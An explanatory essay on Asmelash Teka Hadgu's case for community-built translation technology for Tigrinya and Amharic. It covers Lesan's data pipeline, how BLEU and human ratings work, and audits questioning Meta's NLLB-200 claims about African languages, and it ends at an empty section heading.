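# Asmelash Teka Hadgu on community-built language technology and the ownership of African language data

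## Who Hadgu is, and why African languages lack data

Asmelash Teka Hadgu is a computer scientist from Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Lesan, a company that makes translation and speech software for languages of the Horn of Africa, and a part-time fellow of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. In talks, papers and interviews, he argues that the speakers of a language should build the technology for it and own the organisations that do this work. He also repeatedly criticises how large firms, especially Meta, describe their work on African languages.

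His interest goes back to an undergraduate project in Tigray, which aimed to translate the menus and messages of the operating system Ubuntu, the office suite OpenOffice and the web browser Firefox into Amharic and Tigrinya so that people could use a computer without English. In *Reclaiming Open Science in the Age of AI*, a set of slides for a United Nations conference, Hadgu credits free and open-source software with making the project possible. Anyone may read and change the code of such software, so students could adapt it to what their community needed. He therefore came to language technology through openness, a word he later accuses large firms of hijacking.

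Hadgu earned his doctorate at Leibniz University Hannover in Germany. According to DAIR's profile page, *Asmelash Teka Hadgu*, his research applied machine learning to scholarly communication, crisis communication, and natural language processing (computing with human language) for languages with little data. Shega's *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Is Making Web Content Available in Ethiopian Languages*, an Ethiopian news report from September 2020, names Hadgu and Adam Beaudoin as Lesan's founders. At the time, the company offered Amharic translation to the public and was still testing Tigrinya.

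Lesan explained its purpose in an application to a programme for social ventures, which MIT Solve published as *Lesan*. The company wrote that Ethiopians rely heavily on Wikipedia, but that the local-language editions lacked articles on the country's deadliest diseases. It added that "translate" was among the most common Google searches in Ethiopia. By then, Lesan counted more than 90,000 users and 12 million translations. Some users were translating local reports of the war in Tigray into English for readers abroad.

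Amha (2022) reported in *Machine Translation Startup Lesan Partners with Timinit's DAIR* that Lesan and DAIR formalised their link in August 2022 with a partnership on open-source language tools. As part of it, Hadgu works on software for analysing social media in languages that use the Ge'ez script, including Tigrinya, Tigre and Amharic. A United Nations biography also credits him with speech recognition systems for the region.

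### Millions of speakers, little data

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or speech for training AI systems, however many people speak it. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (Gaim and Park, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10 million native Tigrinya speakers. Estimates for Amharic range from just over 20 million native speakers to about 35 million. Even by the lower estimate, Amharic has about as many native speakers as Dutch, which is not considered low-resource.

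The number of Wikipedia articles in a language is a rough measure of the gap. When Hadgu, Aregawi and Beaudoin described their translation system in *Lesan* (2021), the Tigrinya edition had 217 articles and the Amharic edition 15,009. In December 2026 the counts are 376 and 15,753. The Tigrinya edition has grown by almost three quarters but still has only one article for about every 27,000 native speakers, while the Amharic edition has barely grown in five years. Dutch has 2.2 million articles and English 7.3 million. Icelandic, the language of a country with about 400,000 people, has more than 60,000.

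The wider web looks much the same. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Amharic is used on less than 0.1%, according to W3Techs' *Usage of Amharic as content language* (2026). Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages, is more relevant to AI than a count of websites because developers take much of their training text from it. In the analysis behind DW's *Bridging the AI language gap in Africa and beyond* (2023), Dutch appeared there almost 700 times as often as Amharic. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated tally whose sources nobody has fully audited, puts Amharic at 0.0046% of pages in a 2026 crawl, or about one page in 22,000.

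The languages do have written material. The oldest known inscriptions in the Ge'ez script date from as early as the fourth century, and Hadgu and his co-authors at Lesan found translated books, magazines and newspapers in libraries and media archives. Much of that material is on paper or in scanned files, and someone must convert it to text before a program can train on it. *Charting the Landscape of African NLP* (Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 734 papers, cites an argument by Nigatu and colleagues that the term "low-resource" should cover other kinds of resources and socio-political conditions as well as the amount of text.

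The shortage shrinks when people work on it. The programme for *Automatic Text Processing and Digital Humanities for Ethiopian Language and Culture*, a 2018 University of Hamburg panel at which Hadgu spoke, lists web corpora (collections of online text) of 2 million words for Tigrinya and 17 million for Amharic. Two million words is around twenty novels. By 2021 researchers had assembled a Tigrinya corpus of 40 million tokens, meaning words and punctuation marks. Gaim and Park, who reviewed more than 40 studies of Tigrinya, conclude that datasets made by the community have been the main cause of progress. This supports Hadgu's general approach, but it shows only that a lack of data was holding back progress, and a large firm could in principle collect data too.

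### How a translation system learns

Building a translation system mainly requires a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Text in only one language is of limited use. Developers can gather German-English pairs in bulk from the web, but Gaim and Park found that most studies of Tigrinya translation had fewer than 20,000 pairs.

During training, the program, usually a type of neural network called a Transformer, receives a source sentence and produces the translation piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given the source sentence and the words so far. The training procedure compares these probabilities with what the human translator wrote and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the human's choice slightly more probable. Over many passes through the corpus, the network learns which words and constructions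 correspond, but it learns poorly those that rarely appear.

The structure of Tigrinya makes a small corpus even more limiting. The language forms words by fitting vowels around a root of consonants. The root *s-b-r*, which has to do with breaking, produces *säbärä* ("he broke"), *yisäbbir* ("he breaks") and *sibur* ("broken"). Prefixes and suffixes multiply the forms further, so each one appears less often than an English word would in a text of the same length. The script does not mark doubled consonants, so "he approached" and "he offered" look identical, and a network needs examples of both in context to tell them apart.

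Back-translation makes use of untranslated text. For example, a developer with a modest parallel corpus and a lot of Tigrinya news could use it to try to improve an English-to-Tigrinya system.

1. The developer trains a first system in the reverse direction, Tigrinya to English, on the parallel corpus.
2. That system translates the Tigrinya news into English, with plenty of mistakes.
3. The developer pairs each machine-made English sentence with the genuine Tigrinya sentence it came from, and adds these pairs to the training data for English to Tigrinya.

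Back-translation works because the errors fall on the input side. The final system learns to produce Tigrinya written by people, so it gains fluency and vocabulary even when the English is clumsy. But the first step still needs human translations, and if the reverse system is bad enough, the final system learns very little from the pairs. Lesan builds a base model from parallel text first, then uses back-translation to supplement it.

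### How people score translations

The most direct way to judge a translation is to ask someone who knows both languages. For Lesan's evaluation, expert raters chose short news stories on a range of subjects and scored each output from 0 (makes no sense given the source) to 4 (accurate and fluent). A score of 2 meant that changing a word or two would fix the translation. The developers shuffled the outputs so that raters could not tell which system produced each one. Human rating is slow and expensive, and scores from different panels are hard to compare.

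So researchers mostly rely on benchmarks, fixed test sets on which they score every system in the same way, together with an automatic measure. The usual one has been BLEU, which counts how far the words of an output overlap with those of a human reference translation. It takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then the same share for runs of two, three and four words, and combines them:

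BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four shares. BP is a penalty below 1 that applies when the output is shorter than the reference, so a system cannot earn a high score by outputting only a few safe words. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

If the reference is "your house is near the old market" and the output is "your house is near the old bazaar", the output matches six of the seven single words, five of the six pairs, four of the five triples and three of the four four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so BP is 1. The four shares multiply to 3/7, whose fourth root is about 0.81, giving a BLEU score of 81. Replacing "bazaar" with "prison" also gives 81, even though "bazaar" is a good translation and "prison" gives the wrong location.

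The problem gets worse in a language with rich word forms. Gaim and Park give the example of *bet*, "house". *Betka* means "your house" when the speaker addresses a man, and *betki* when the speaker addresses a woman. The English phrase doesn't indicate which to choose, so both are correct translations. But if the human reference has *betka* and the system writes *betki*, BLEU records a complete miss, exactly as it would for "prison".

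A mismatch also lowers the score more in such a language, because its sentences have fewer and longer words. If the Tigrinya sentence has five words where the English has seven, one mismatch in the first word leaves shares of 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and the score is 67 instead of 81. In practice, researchers add up the counts over a whole test set before they calculate the score, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. Alabi and colleagues call BLEU inadequate for the morphologically rich languages of Africa. They note that researchers have developed alternatives such as AfriCOMET, which uses a neural network's representation of the sentences instead of matching words, but that AfriCOMET covers few languages so far.

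BLEU is still useful for comparing two systems on the same test set in the same translation direction, but it is close to useless as an absolute grade. Gaim and Park report a score of 32.64 for one Tigrinya system from 2020, and a reader can't judge from that score alone whether a nurse or a journalist could rely on the output.

### What Meta claimed in 2022

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, released NLLB-200 (short for "No Language Left Behind"), a single model that translates among 200 languages. One advantage of this design is that the model can apply some of what it learns from languages with plenty of data to related languages with little. Meta also released FLORES-200, a benchmark that has the same sentences in each of the languages, so that researchers can test translation between any pair. Two hundred languages give 39,800 directions of translation, and for most of them no comparable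 test existed. Both releases are now standard, and Alabi and colleagues list them among the representative translation models and datasets for African languages.

The dispute began with how Meta described the results. Hadgu's slides quote the company as announcing a single model with "state-of-the-art results" across 200 languages and saying that "NLLB-200 supports 55 African languages with high-quality results." A benchmark can show that a system is state of the art, meaning that it beats earlier systems, but it may still translate badly if the earlier systems were worse. Whether the results are "high-quality" depends on what people can do with them in each of the 55 languages, and an overlap score is weak evidence of that.

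Hadgu took up the point in a March 2023 talk, announced in the University of Cambridge's *Navigating the AI Hype* (2023). The abstract enthusiastically describes what language technology could do for education and health care in Africa, and names Meta as a source of hype about it. Hadgu, Azunre and Gebru (2023) went further in *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, writing that Meta's publications gave the impression that translation for these languages was nearly solved, and that this had done harm, partly by drawing resources away from local startups that serve particular communities.

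Hadgu's alternative is what he calls a "community rooted" approach. He told DW that developers can build useful models from "small, carefully curated data sets" and understand their limits, whereas a single huge model for all languages is "almost impossible to audit". He also wants contributors to be paid and African founders to own the technology, so that its earnings go back to the communities it came from.

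People who accept Hadgu's goal can still disagree with him on two points. The first is the factual question of whether small systems built this way translate as well as a large multilingual model, which can draw on 199 other languages. The second is control over the data, because open data lets a student in Tigray build on other people's work, as Hadgu once did with Firefox, but also lets Meta build on the student's work.

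## How Hadgu would build language technology

Hadgu's first objection to scraping, the automatic collection of text from the web, is that it leaves out many speakers. A program that gathers Tigrinya pages finds only what people have typed and published, which includes very little of how a farmer or a grandmother talks. Hadgu told the MacArthur Foundation, which funds DAIR, that a company relying on scraping "would miss the full range of populations in Tigray".

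Dialects are his main example. Lesan has collected colloquial speech and dialect material that isn't online, and can now translate English into the Enderta dialect of Tigrinya. His argument against the idea that "scale is all you need" is strong here, because more scraping can't recover material that isn't on the web. A large firm that covers 200 languages could also hire dialect speakers, but it has little commercial reason to treat Enderta separately. Hadgu finds that speakers are "very, very happy" to hear that Lesan wants their dialect.

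Curation also makes it practical to audit a system, as Hadgu wants. If the system mistranslates medical terms, developers who chose every book can check which health texts they included and commission more. Paul Azunre, who founded the Ghanaian service Khaya and wrote the 2023 paper on hype with Hadgu and Gebru, told the foundation more bluntly that large firms generate data for African languages automatically, in ways they "wouldn't do for their own languages". He overstates the contrast, because researchers developed back-translation, one such automatic method, on pairs such as English and German, and Lesan uses it too. It's fairer to say that automatic data can supplement careful human translation but is a poor substitute for it.

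Hadgu's slides describe fair pay for speakers as payment for expertise. Someone who knows how people in a particular district talk has expertise that the developers lack. He also argues for African founders on the basis of knowledge and motivation as well as money. He told DW that "Talent is everywhere, opportunity is not", and that for any Ghanaian language there will be a Ghanaian with the passion and ability to build the best system.

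### An internet for elders

Hadgu's most personal example concerns people who may not write. Rebernik recounts in *Timnit Gebru*, a 2023 profile of DAIR's founder, that Hadgu grew up with his great-grandmother's bedtime stories. Hadgu's parents live in Tigray and speak Tigrinya, while his son, then two, was growing up in Berlin and would probably prefer English. Hadgu still wants the boy to hear his grandparents' stories.

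In *An Internet for Our Elders*, Hadgu, Hanna and Gebru turn this wish into a general proposal for an internet that people can use by voice in their own language, even if they cannot read or use a standard screen and keyboard. Elders could attend religious services from home, search for answers and tell stories to relatives abroad. The essay is part of a series of speculative pieces about the near future, and no such service exists yet.

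Translating a Tigrinya-speaking grandmother's spoken story for an English-speaking child takes three programs. Speech recognition turns her speech into Tigrinya text, machine translation turns that text into English, and text-to-speech software reads the English aloud. Lesan is working on all three. Errors in one program carry over to the next. If the recogniser gets one word in ten wrong, a ten-word sentence will contain, on average, one mistake when it reaches the translation program, which has no recording to check against. Recordings of older speakers and of different dialects therefore matter a lot for this task, probably more than for translating Wikipedia.

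### Lesan's pipeline, step by step

Lesan's 2021 translation system is the best-documented example of Hadgu's approach. Most of the pipeline Hadgu and colleagues describe exists to produce a parallel corpus.

The first source was translated books and magazines from partner libraries, archives and media companies. The second was the web, where Lesan crawled news sites, blogs, and religious and legal sites that carry the same stories in two languages. Hadgu therefore objects to relying on scraping alone, and he writes in his slides that "we don't just scrape the web". The 2021 paper mentions partnerships for the printed material but no agreements with the owners of the websites, so Lesan's practice for that part of the corpus looks much like everyone else's.

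A scanned page is only a picture, so Lesan next runs optical character recognition, software that turns the characters in an image into text. The company built its own version for the Ge'ez script, also called Ethiopic, which has more than 200 characters. Most combine a consonant's basic shape with a small change that marks the vowel. ቡ (*bu*) and ቢ (*bi*) differ only in where a short stroke joins the right leg, and that stroke is easy to misread on a worn newspaper page. If the software reads *betka* as *betki*, "your house" changes from the form for addressing a man to the form for addressing a woman, and a simple spell-checker would miss the error because both are real words. A correction stage called post-editing then fixes wrong characters and words.

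Other programs strip the formatting code from web pages, remove duplicates, identify the language and split the text into sentences. Identifying the language takes some care, because Amharic and Tigrinya share a script.

Lesan now has, for instance, the Tigrinya and English editions of a magazine, but no record of which sentence translates which. Editors cut and reorder stories, so matching sentences in order would soon produce wrong pairs. If each edition has 10,000 sentences, there are 100 million possible pairs. One program narrows these to plausible candidates, and another scores them using a method similar to one the researcher Marcin Junczys-Dowmunt published in 2018.

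The scoring uses two translation models, one for each direction. Given an English sentence x, the first model assigns a probability to each successive word of the Tigrinya candidate y. The cross-entropy averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

H(y|x) = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of words in y, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. A low H means y is a likely translation of x. H is about 0.7 if each word has a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if each has a probability of one in a hundred. The second model calculates H(x|y) in the opposite direction, and Lesan combines the two in a weighted average.

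Using both directions catches pairs that look acceptable in only one. Suppose the English sentence is "The clinic in Adwa ran out of insulin on Tuesday" and the Tigrinya candidate means "It happened on Tuesday". The short Tigrinya sentence may be fairly easy to predict from the English, with an H of perhaps 1. But it doesn't mention a clinic, Adwa or insulin, so H in the other direction might be 4. With equal weights the average is 2.5, far worse than the 0.7 of a good pair, so the program can reject the match.

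The two scoring models must be trained on sentences that someone has already paired, so the process cannot start without human work. DW reported in 2023 that Lesan's contributors find trustworthy books and newspapers, digitise them, translate them, and align the original and the translation sentence by sentence.

Once the corpus is ready, Lesan trains its Transformer models with OpenNMT, a free toolkit, and then adds untranslated text through back-translation. The paper cites work on back-translation by Sergey Edunov and colleagues, and it thanks Edunov, of Facebook AI Research, for feedback on the pipeline. Shega reported that Lesan had gone through a Facebook startup accelerator in London. Hadgu has criticised Meta but has also used its research and, in Lesan's early years, its help.

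The 2021 paper describes no collection of dialects. The Lesan system that scored higher than Google Translate and Microsoft Translator in the company's test that year had learned from books, magazines and web pages. This weakens the claim in the MacArthur Foundation's profile that Lesan's lead resulted from ethical sourcing, including payments to dialect speakers. The results may support careful curation, but the test did not measure whether paying dialect speakers improves a translation system.

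### What contributors receive

Hadgu has described Lesan's treatment of contributors several times, always briefly. He told DW that the company worked mainly with students "who just love their language", gave them tasks and rewarded them financially. According to the MacArthur Foundation, Lesan pays speakers for expertise in various dialects and treats the people who work on the model as partners. It is less clear whether contributors to an earlier project were paid. For Lesan AI's *Machine Translation Evaluation Dataset for Amharic* (2020), the company gathered reference translations by crowdsourcing, or dividing a job among many people, who may be volunteers or paid by the piece.

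Lesan does not appear to have published pay rates or contracts, and there seem to be no public accounts by contributors. Outsiders therefore have only the word of Hadgu and DAIR's funder that the pay is fair. The term "partner" is also unclear, since it could mean that contributors own a share of the company or only that the developers listen to their advice. Hadgu speaks of ownership by African founders, which does not necessarily include contributors.

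DAIR has been more explicit about its own standards. In its illustrated booklet *Towards truly community-centered research*, DAIR treats taking part in research as labour and asks whether community collaborators receive the same funds, acknowledgement, opportunities and respect as researchers. DAIR deliberately frames its principles as questions instead of rules, and Lesan is a separate company, so the booklet does not bind Lesan.

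A company can advertise a reasonable rate and still underpay data workers, the people who collect, translate, label or check the data behind AI. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (2025), from DAIR's research by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, reviews several ways these workers lose money. Some outsourcing companies don't pay for breaks, overtime or training. On online platforms, clients can reject completed work, and workers can't withdraw their earnings until they reach a minimum. If the minimum is $10, someone who stops after earning $8 gets nothing.

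The paper also explains how DAIR and its partners paid participants in the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which 25 data workers from ten countries investigated their own workplaces between 2023 and 2025. The organisers paid each worker €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours, a total of €1,750 to €2,450. They chose this rate because it matched the pay of entry-level researchers at German academic institutions and was the most they could afford. The workers kept authorship and ownership of what they made, and each inquiry had a separate budget for interviewees and for collaborators such as illustrators. The organisers published their contract and consent templates for others to use.

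One of the 25, Botlhokwa Ranta, had moderated content for Meta through Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi. She interviewed other migrant women who had worked there and learned that some dismissed workers were stranded in Kenya with debts and expiring visas. She and the organisers helped set up a fund that let 11 women get new passports and fly home. This kind of support is expensive, and the project's lead recalls on the Data Workers' Inquiry website that funding was hard to find and that Gebru was the first to agree to provide it.

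People at the institute where Hadgu is a fellow have shown that it's possible to publish a pay rate, the reasons for it and the contract. If Lesan did the same, others could judge how well it follows its own principle. Hadgu is not an author of this research, though, and Lesan's contributors do different work. A rate based on German academic salaries may also be the wrong benchmark for students in Ethiopia.

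### DAIR and the Huniki Federation

Before setting up DAIR in 2021, Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google. By her account, the company fired her in December 2020 for standing by a paper on the dangers of AI. According to Rebernik, DAIR had a team of 15 by 2023, including engineers, social scientists, labour organisers and refugee advocates. They live in North America, Europe and Africa, and the essay on elders presents this spread as essential to the institute's work, because researchers can stay in their communities instead of moving to a central office. The arrangement also allows emigrants to take part. Hadgu was living in Berlin in 2023, and Shega reported in 2020 that Lesan had teams in Germany and Ethiopia.

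The MacArthur Foundation has given DAIR $2.25 million since 2023. Lesan is a for-profit company that needs customers, and being small puts it at a disadvantage with some of them. An aid agency that needs language technology for Amharic, Twi and isiZulu can buy all three from Google, or find three small companies and negotiate with each.

According to DAIR's *Huniki Federation*, DAIR is incubating a federation of language technology startups that hire locally and build models for specific tasks. The members it shows are Lesan, Khaya, Ghana NLP, Lelapa AI, Algorine and DAIR. The companies remain independent but can share data and resources and approach large clients together. Customers would use all the members' systems through one interface. The MacArthur Foundation traces the inspiration to the war in Tigray, when Gebru saw the effects of American social media platforms that could not properly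 monitor posts in languages such as Tigrinya.

Sharing data will help some members more than others. Amharic text can help a Tigrinya system because the two languages are related, but it would do little for Twi. Members with unrelated languages can still share software, customers and computing power. DAIR wants the federation to run on a small, custom-built data centre instead of renting capacity from large technology companies. That is more realistic if the models are small too. Lelapa AI reported in June 2025 that a public competition had shrunk InkubaLM, its multilingual language model, by 75% while preserving its performance.

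Huniki also requires its members to source data ethically. This could commit Lesan to a standard that others can enforce, depending on what the rule demands and who checks compliance. The federation doesn't appear to have published either.

It's hard to tell how much of the plan exists in December 2026. Huniki's website offers machine translation, speech tools, benchmarking and custom models, and invites companies to get in touch. But DAIR still writes about the single interface and the data centre in the future tense, and there seems to be no public announcement that either is running. The MacArthur Foundation's undated profile says the federation is finalising its membership requirements. For now, Huniki looks like a group of working companies that market their services together and hope to share much more.

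### How Masakhane differs

Masakhane, a network of researchers across Africa, has pursued a similar goal by a different method. In *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI*, Chair (2026) dates its founding to 2019 and translates its isiZulu name as "we build together". Masakhane uses participatory research, in which speakers of a language take part as researchers even if they have no formal training. They judge the output, share the credit as authors and help make decisions that a developer ordinarily makes alone, such as which sentences to collect, which translations to buy and what counts as a good result. Masakhane's members have used this approach to produce translation datasets and benchmarks for more than 30 African languages.

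Hadgu's connection with Masakhane seems friendly but fairly loose. DW reported that he was "in regular contact" with Masakhane and GhanaNLP. DAIR and Masakhane both sponsored the 2025 AfricaNLP workshop, as did Google DeepMind, Apple and Meta. He does not necessarily speak for Masakhane or share its policies.

A volunteer network can work on a language that has no paying customers, and its members gain skills and publications. But people who can't afford to work for free will struggle to join, and nobody has to keep the system running after a paper comes out. A company can pay contributors and has to maintain its service, because customers will leave if it fails, but it will tend to choose languages that bring in money. Hadgu's emphasis on pay and ownership makes most sense as a response to the weaknesses of volunteering, though his model may well leave out the smallest languages.

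Masakhane no longer relies only on volunteers. Its research foundation anchors the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which has professional managers and a five-year plan. Chair, who leads the Hub, writes that it aims to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages through "community-led processes, rather than extractive collection". She estimates that 500 hours is enough to fine-tune a speech recogniser to about ten errors per hundred words. Fine-tuning adapts a model already trained on other data, so even if she's right, small curated datasets may work best combined with large models, which is not quite what Hadgu argues.

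The Hub also gives grants. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the Hub chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications for grants of up to $250,000 each, in a programme with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org. According to Microsoft, the projects cover more than 50 languages, including Amharic, the smaller Ethiopian language Awngi and Tanzanian Sign Language, and some of the recipients are startups. ICTworks' *Apply Now* says every project must contribute openly licensed resources. A company like Lesan could use such a grant to pay its contributors, but Microsoft and Google could then also use the resources it produced.

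## Can small local systems match one large multilingual model?

Translating between every pair of 100 languages would take 9,900 separate models, one for each direction. A single multilingual model can handle every direction, which makes it much cheaper to train and maintain. Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, showed that it can also translate better where data is scarce. They trained one Google model on 25 billion sentence pairs covering 103 languages and compared it with separate models for each pair. When they gave every language an equal share of the training examples, translation for the languages with the least data was far better than with separate models, especially into English. Translation got worse for languages with plenty of data, because they had to share a network of fixed size, but that matters little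 to speakers of a language with little data, such as Tigrinya.

Training one model on several languages helps because what it learns from one can improve its handling of another. *Bet* means "house" in both Amharic and Tigrinya, so training on an Amharic sentence about a house can adjust parts of the network that the model also uses for Tigrinya. Every language that the model learns to translate into English also gives it more training in producing English.

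In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues (2022) attribute the results of NLLB-200, Meta's 200-language model, partly to this sharing. They trained it on 55 African languages, while the earlier African models they compared it with were trained on 6 to 10. From Hausa into English, NLLB-200 scored 38.5 on a variant of BLEU, a word-overlap score, compared with 16.3 for an earlier model. Across 102 directions between English and low-resource languages, it averaged 35.8, compared with 34.1 for Google Translate. But MMTAfrica, one of the smaller models, scored higher than NLLB-200 from English into Swahili, with 40.1 to 37.9.

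A large model can also reach languages that no company serves. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (Bapna, Caswell and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google model trained on parallel text for about 100 languages and on untranslated text alone for another 1,000. The work added 24 languages to Google Translate, including Tigrinya. Without translations to learn from, the model can confuse words that appear in similar contexts, such as by translating "tiger" as "miniature crocodile". Its coverage is still much wider than that of Lesan, which translated among three languages in 2021, or Khaya, the Ghanaian service, which covers five according to *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026).

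Meta has since expanded its coverage to more than 1,600 languages with the system presented in *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), though by the team's own estimate it understands only a little over 400 "sufficiently well". Many of the other languages would realistically have no translation system without it.

### Hadgu's case against one model for everything

Hadgu objects to the quality of a large multilingual model and, as he told DW, to how hard it is to audit. On quality, he and Gebru wrote in a 2025 Scientific American opinion article, *Replacing Federal Workers with Chatbots Would Be a Dystopian Nightmare*, "A tool that supposedly does everything won't be able to do anything well." He doesn't dispute that a large model covers more languages.

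Their main evidence is Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Older recognisers got words wrong or misspelled them, but Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody spoke. Researchers at four universities found that when it transcribed a remark about a boy taking an umbrella, it added that he "killed a number of people".

Hadgu and Gebru trace this to how Whisper produces text. It predicts each piece partly from the sound and partly from which words are likely to come next. OpenAI trained it on large amounts of messy data without precisely aligning the text with the audio, so a likely phrase can replace what the speaker said. These errors are hard to catch because the text reads smoothly and has no misspelling to raise suspicion.

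Whisper is a weak example of a model for everything, though, because it handles only speech. Lesan, a small company, uses translation models similar in design to the one Hadgu and Gebru blame, so they can also invent fluent text. Careful curation may make such errors rarer, but the article gives no error rates for a curated system, and its examples are all in English.

### Lesan's results on Amharic and Tigrinya

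Lesan's 2021 evaluation is better evidence that a small company can compete. Expert raters scored shuffled translations of 20 short news stories on a scale from 0 to 4. The table shows the average score per sentence and then the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores varied.

| Direction | Lesan | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| English to Amharic | 3.25 ± 0.38 | Google, 2.98 ± 0.30 |
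| Amharic to English | 2.68 ± 0.41 | Google, 2.58 ± 0.54 |
| Tigrinya to English | 2.78 ± 0.31 | Microsoft, 2.01 ± 0.63 |
| English to Tigrinya | 2.33 ± 0.63 | Microsoft, 2.32 ± 0.60 |
| Tigrinya to Amharic | 1.94 ± 0.50 | Microsoft, 1.60 ± 0.44 |
| Amharic to Tigrinya | 1.94 ± 0.47 | Microsoft, 1.92 ± 0.43 |

Hadgu and colleagues write that Lesan outperformed the commercial systems in all six directions, which is true of the averages. But some of the leads are tiny. If the standard deviations describe variation among the 20 stories, the uncertainty (standard error) in the difference between two averages is roughly:

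√((s₁² + s₂²) / 20)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. From Tigrinya to English, the formula gives 0.16, and Lesan's lead of 0.77 is almost five times as large. From English to Tigrinya, it gives 0.19, and the lead is only 0.01. By this rough measure, Lesan was clearly ahead from Tigrinya to English, from English to Amharic and from Tigrinya to Amharic, and tied in the other three directions.

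Lesan's developers ran the test themselves and don't say how many raters they used. They compared Lesan with Google Translate only on Amharic–English because Google did not yet offer Tigrinya. Offering Tigrinya before Google did was useful to Tigrinya speakers, but it doesn't show that Lesan translated better than Google.

Google had added Tigrinya by the time of a follow-up study. In *Error Analysis of Tigrinya*, Abdelkadir, Abadi and Hadgu (2023) used Google, Microsoft and Lesan to translate snippets from 806 articles on culture, business, politics and science. On the study's poster, they report quality problems in 61.2% of translations. Mistranslations and omissions were the most common errors, and the systems did worse from Tigrinya into English than from English into Tigrinya.

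Those figures pool all three systems, so they don't show whether Lesan kept its lead. The team published separate ratings for each system in NegasiHaile's *Dataset for Tigrinya-English Machine Translation Evaluation*, and anyone can calculate a ranking from them. Outside researchers working on *TIGQA* (2024), a set of questions and answers in Tigrinya, tried three public systems, including Lesan, and found the fewest errors in Google's output. They were looking for a way to translate an English question-answering dataset, so the result may not hold for news or conversation.

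### The audit of NLLB-200

Hadgu had called huge models almost impossible to audit, but in 2023 he, Azunre and Gebru audited part of NLLB-200. They could do so because Meta had released its benchmark and details of its training data, so a model's openness seems to affect whether it can be audited at least as much as its size does.

About half of the Amharic sentences in the English–Amharic training data came with a web address. In *Combating Harmful Hype in Natural Language Processing*, the three researchers traced 19.84% of these, or 1.58 million sentences, to eight sites. They concluded that none of the sites has Amharic written by people, and that systems such as Google Translate probably produced the text.

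The harm depends on the direction of translation. Back-translation also uses machine-made text, but only as input. If NLLB-200 is trained to produce machine-made Amharic, it learns the older system's mistakes. The problem should therefore be worst when translating from English into Amharic. It might do little harm in the other direction if a person wrote the English.

The audit also found that 1.2% of the sentences in the Amharic collection, 2% in the Tigrinya and 3.2% in the Oromo were in the wrong language. This is a much weaker criticism, because Meta's data was fairly clean compared with Google's own web text. When Bapna and colleagues checked that text in 72 languages, the median share in the right language was only 80%.

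The researchers then put some Amharic sentences from FLORES-200, Meta's benchmark, into Google Translate and got back the benchmark's English word for word. They suspected that the benchmark's human translators had used Google Translate, as Lesan had seen its own hired translators do. The evidence is indirect, because the FLORES sentences were originally in English, and a person who translated a simple one literally could also produce Amharic that Google Translate turns back into the original. The researchers list five such matches in the audit but don't estimate how common they are.

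### The test on Twi

The audit tested translation quality only on Twi, a language of Ghana. The table gives BLEU scores. For NLLB, each row shows the better score from two settings.

| Test | Khaya | Google | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday Twi to English | 29.7 | 28.0 | 6.90 |
| English to everyday Twi | 15.2 | 15.6 | 8.12 |
| Twi news to English | 8.30 | 18.4 | 10.3 |
| English news to Twi | 8.47 | 8.62 | 7.02 |

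The two settings correspond to two dialects, Asante and Akuapem, which Meta had labelled "Akan" and "Twi". Both are dialects of Twi, spoken by the Akan people. A Ghanaian developer would probably have caught the mistake before release.

These scores support the complaint that Meta oversold its model. It's hard to call results "high-quality" when the model scores 6.90 on everyday speech and two other systems score about 28. But the scores don't show that local systems beat large ones. Google's system also comes from a multilingual model, and it roughly tied with Khaya on everyday speech and scored more than twice as high as Khaya when translating news into English. Khaya came last in that news test, behind even Meta's NLLB. Azunre and his colleagues collected the everyday test sentences, which may have favored Khaya, their own system.

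The audit tested only the smallest NLLB model, which has 600 million parameters, because it was close in size to Google's compact models. Meta's full NLLB model has 54.5 billion parameters, and evidence from Amharic suggests that the difference in size matters a great deal.

In *Error Analysis of Multilingual Language Models in Machine Translation*, Alemyehu, Zahera and Ngonga Ngomo (2024) ran four NLLB models on Lesan's public Amharic test set, and three students at Addis Ababa University graded the output. From English into Amharic, the model with 3.3 billion parameters received 76.1% of the available marks and the smallest model 38.6%, although their BLEU scores were almost the same, at 22.00 and 20.85. The students agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so the exact marks are unreliable, but a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference in quality.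 The Twi result may therefore be unfair to Meta's larger models, and BLEU alone would be a poor way to check.

The same study gives some support to Hadgu's argument about local knowledge. Every model that Alemyehu and colleagues tested got the name of Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, wrong when translating into English. The smallest NLLB model turned Gojam, an area of Ethiopia, into Gujarat in India. The same models did well on Russia and Pakistan.

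### Later checks of FLORES-200

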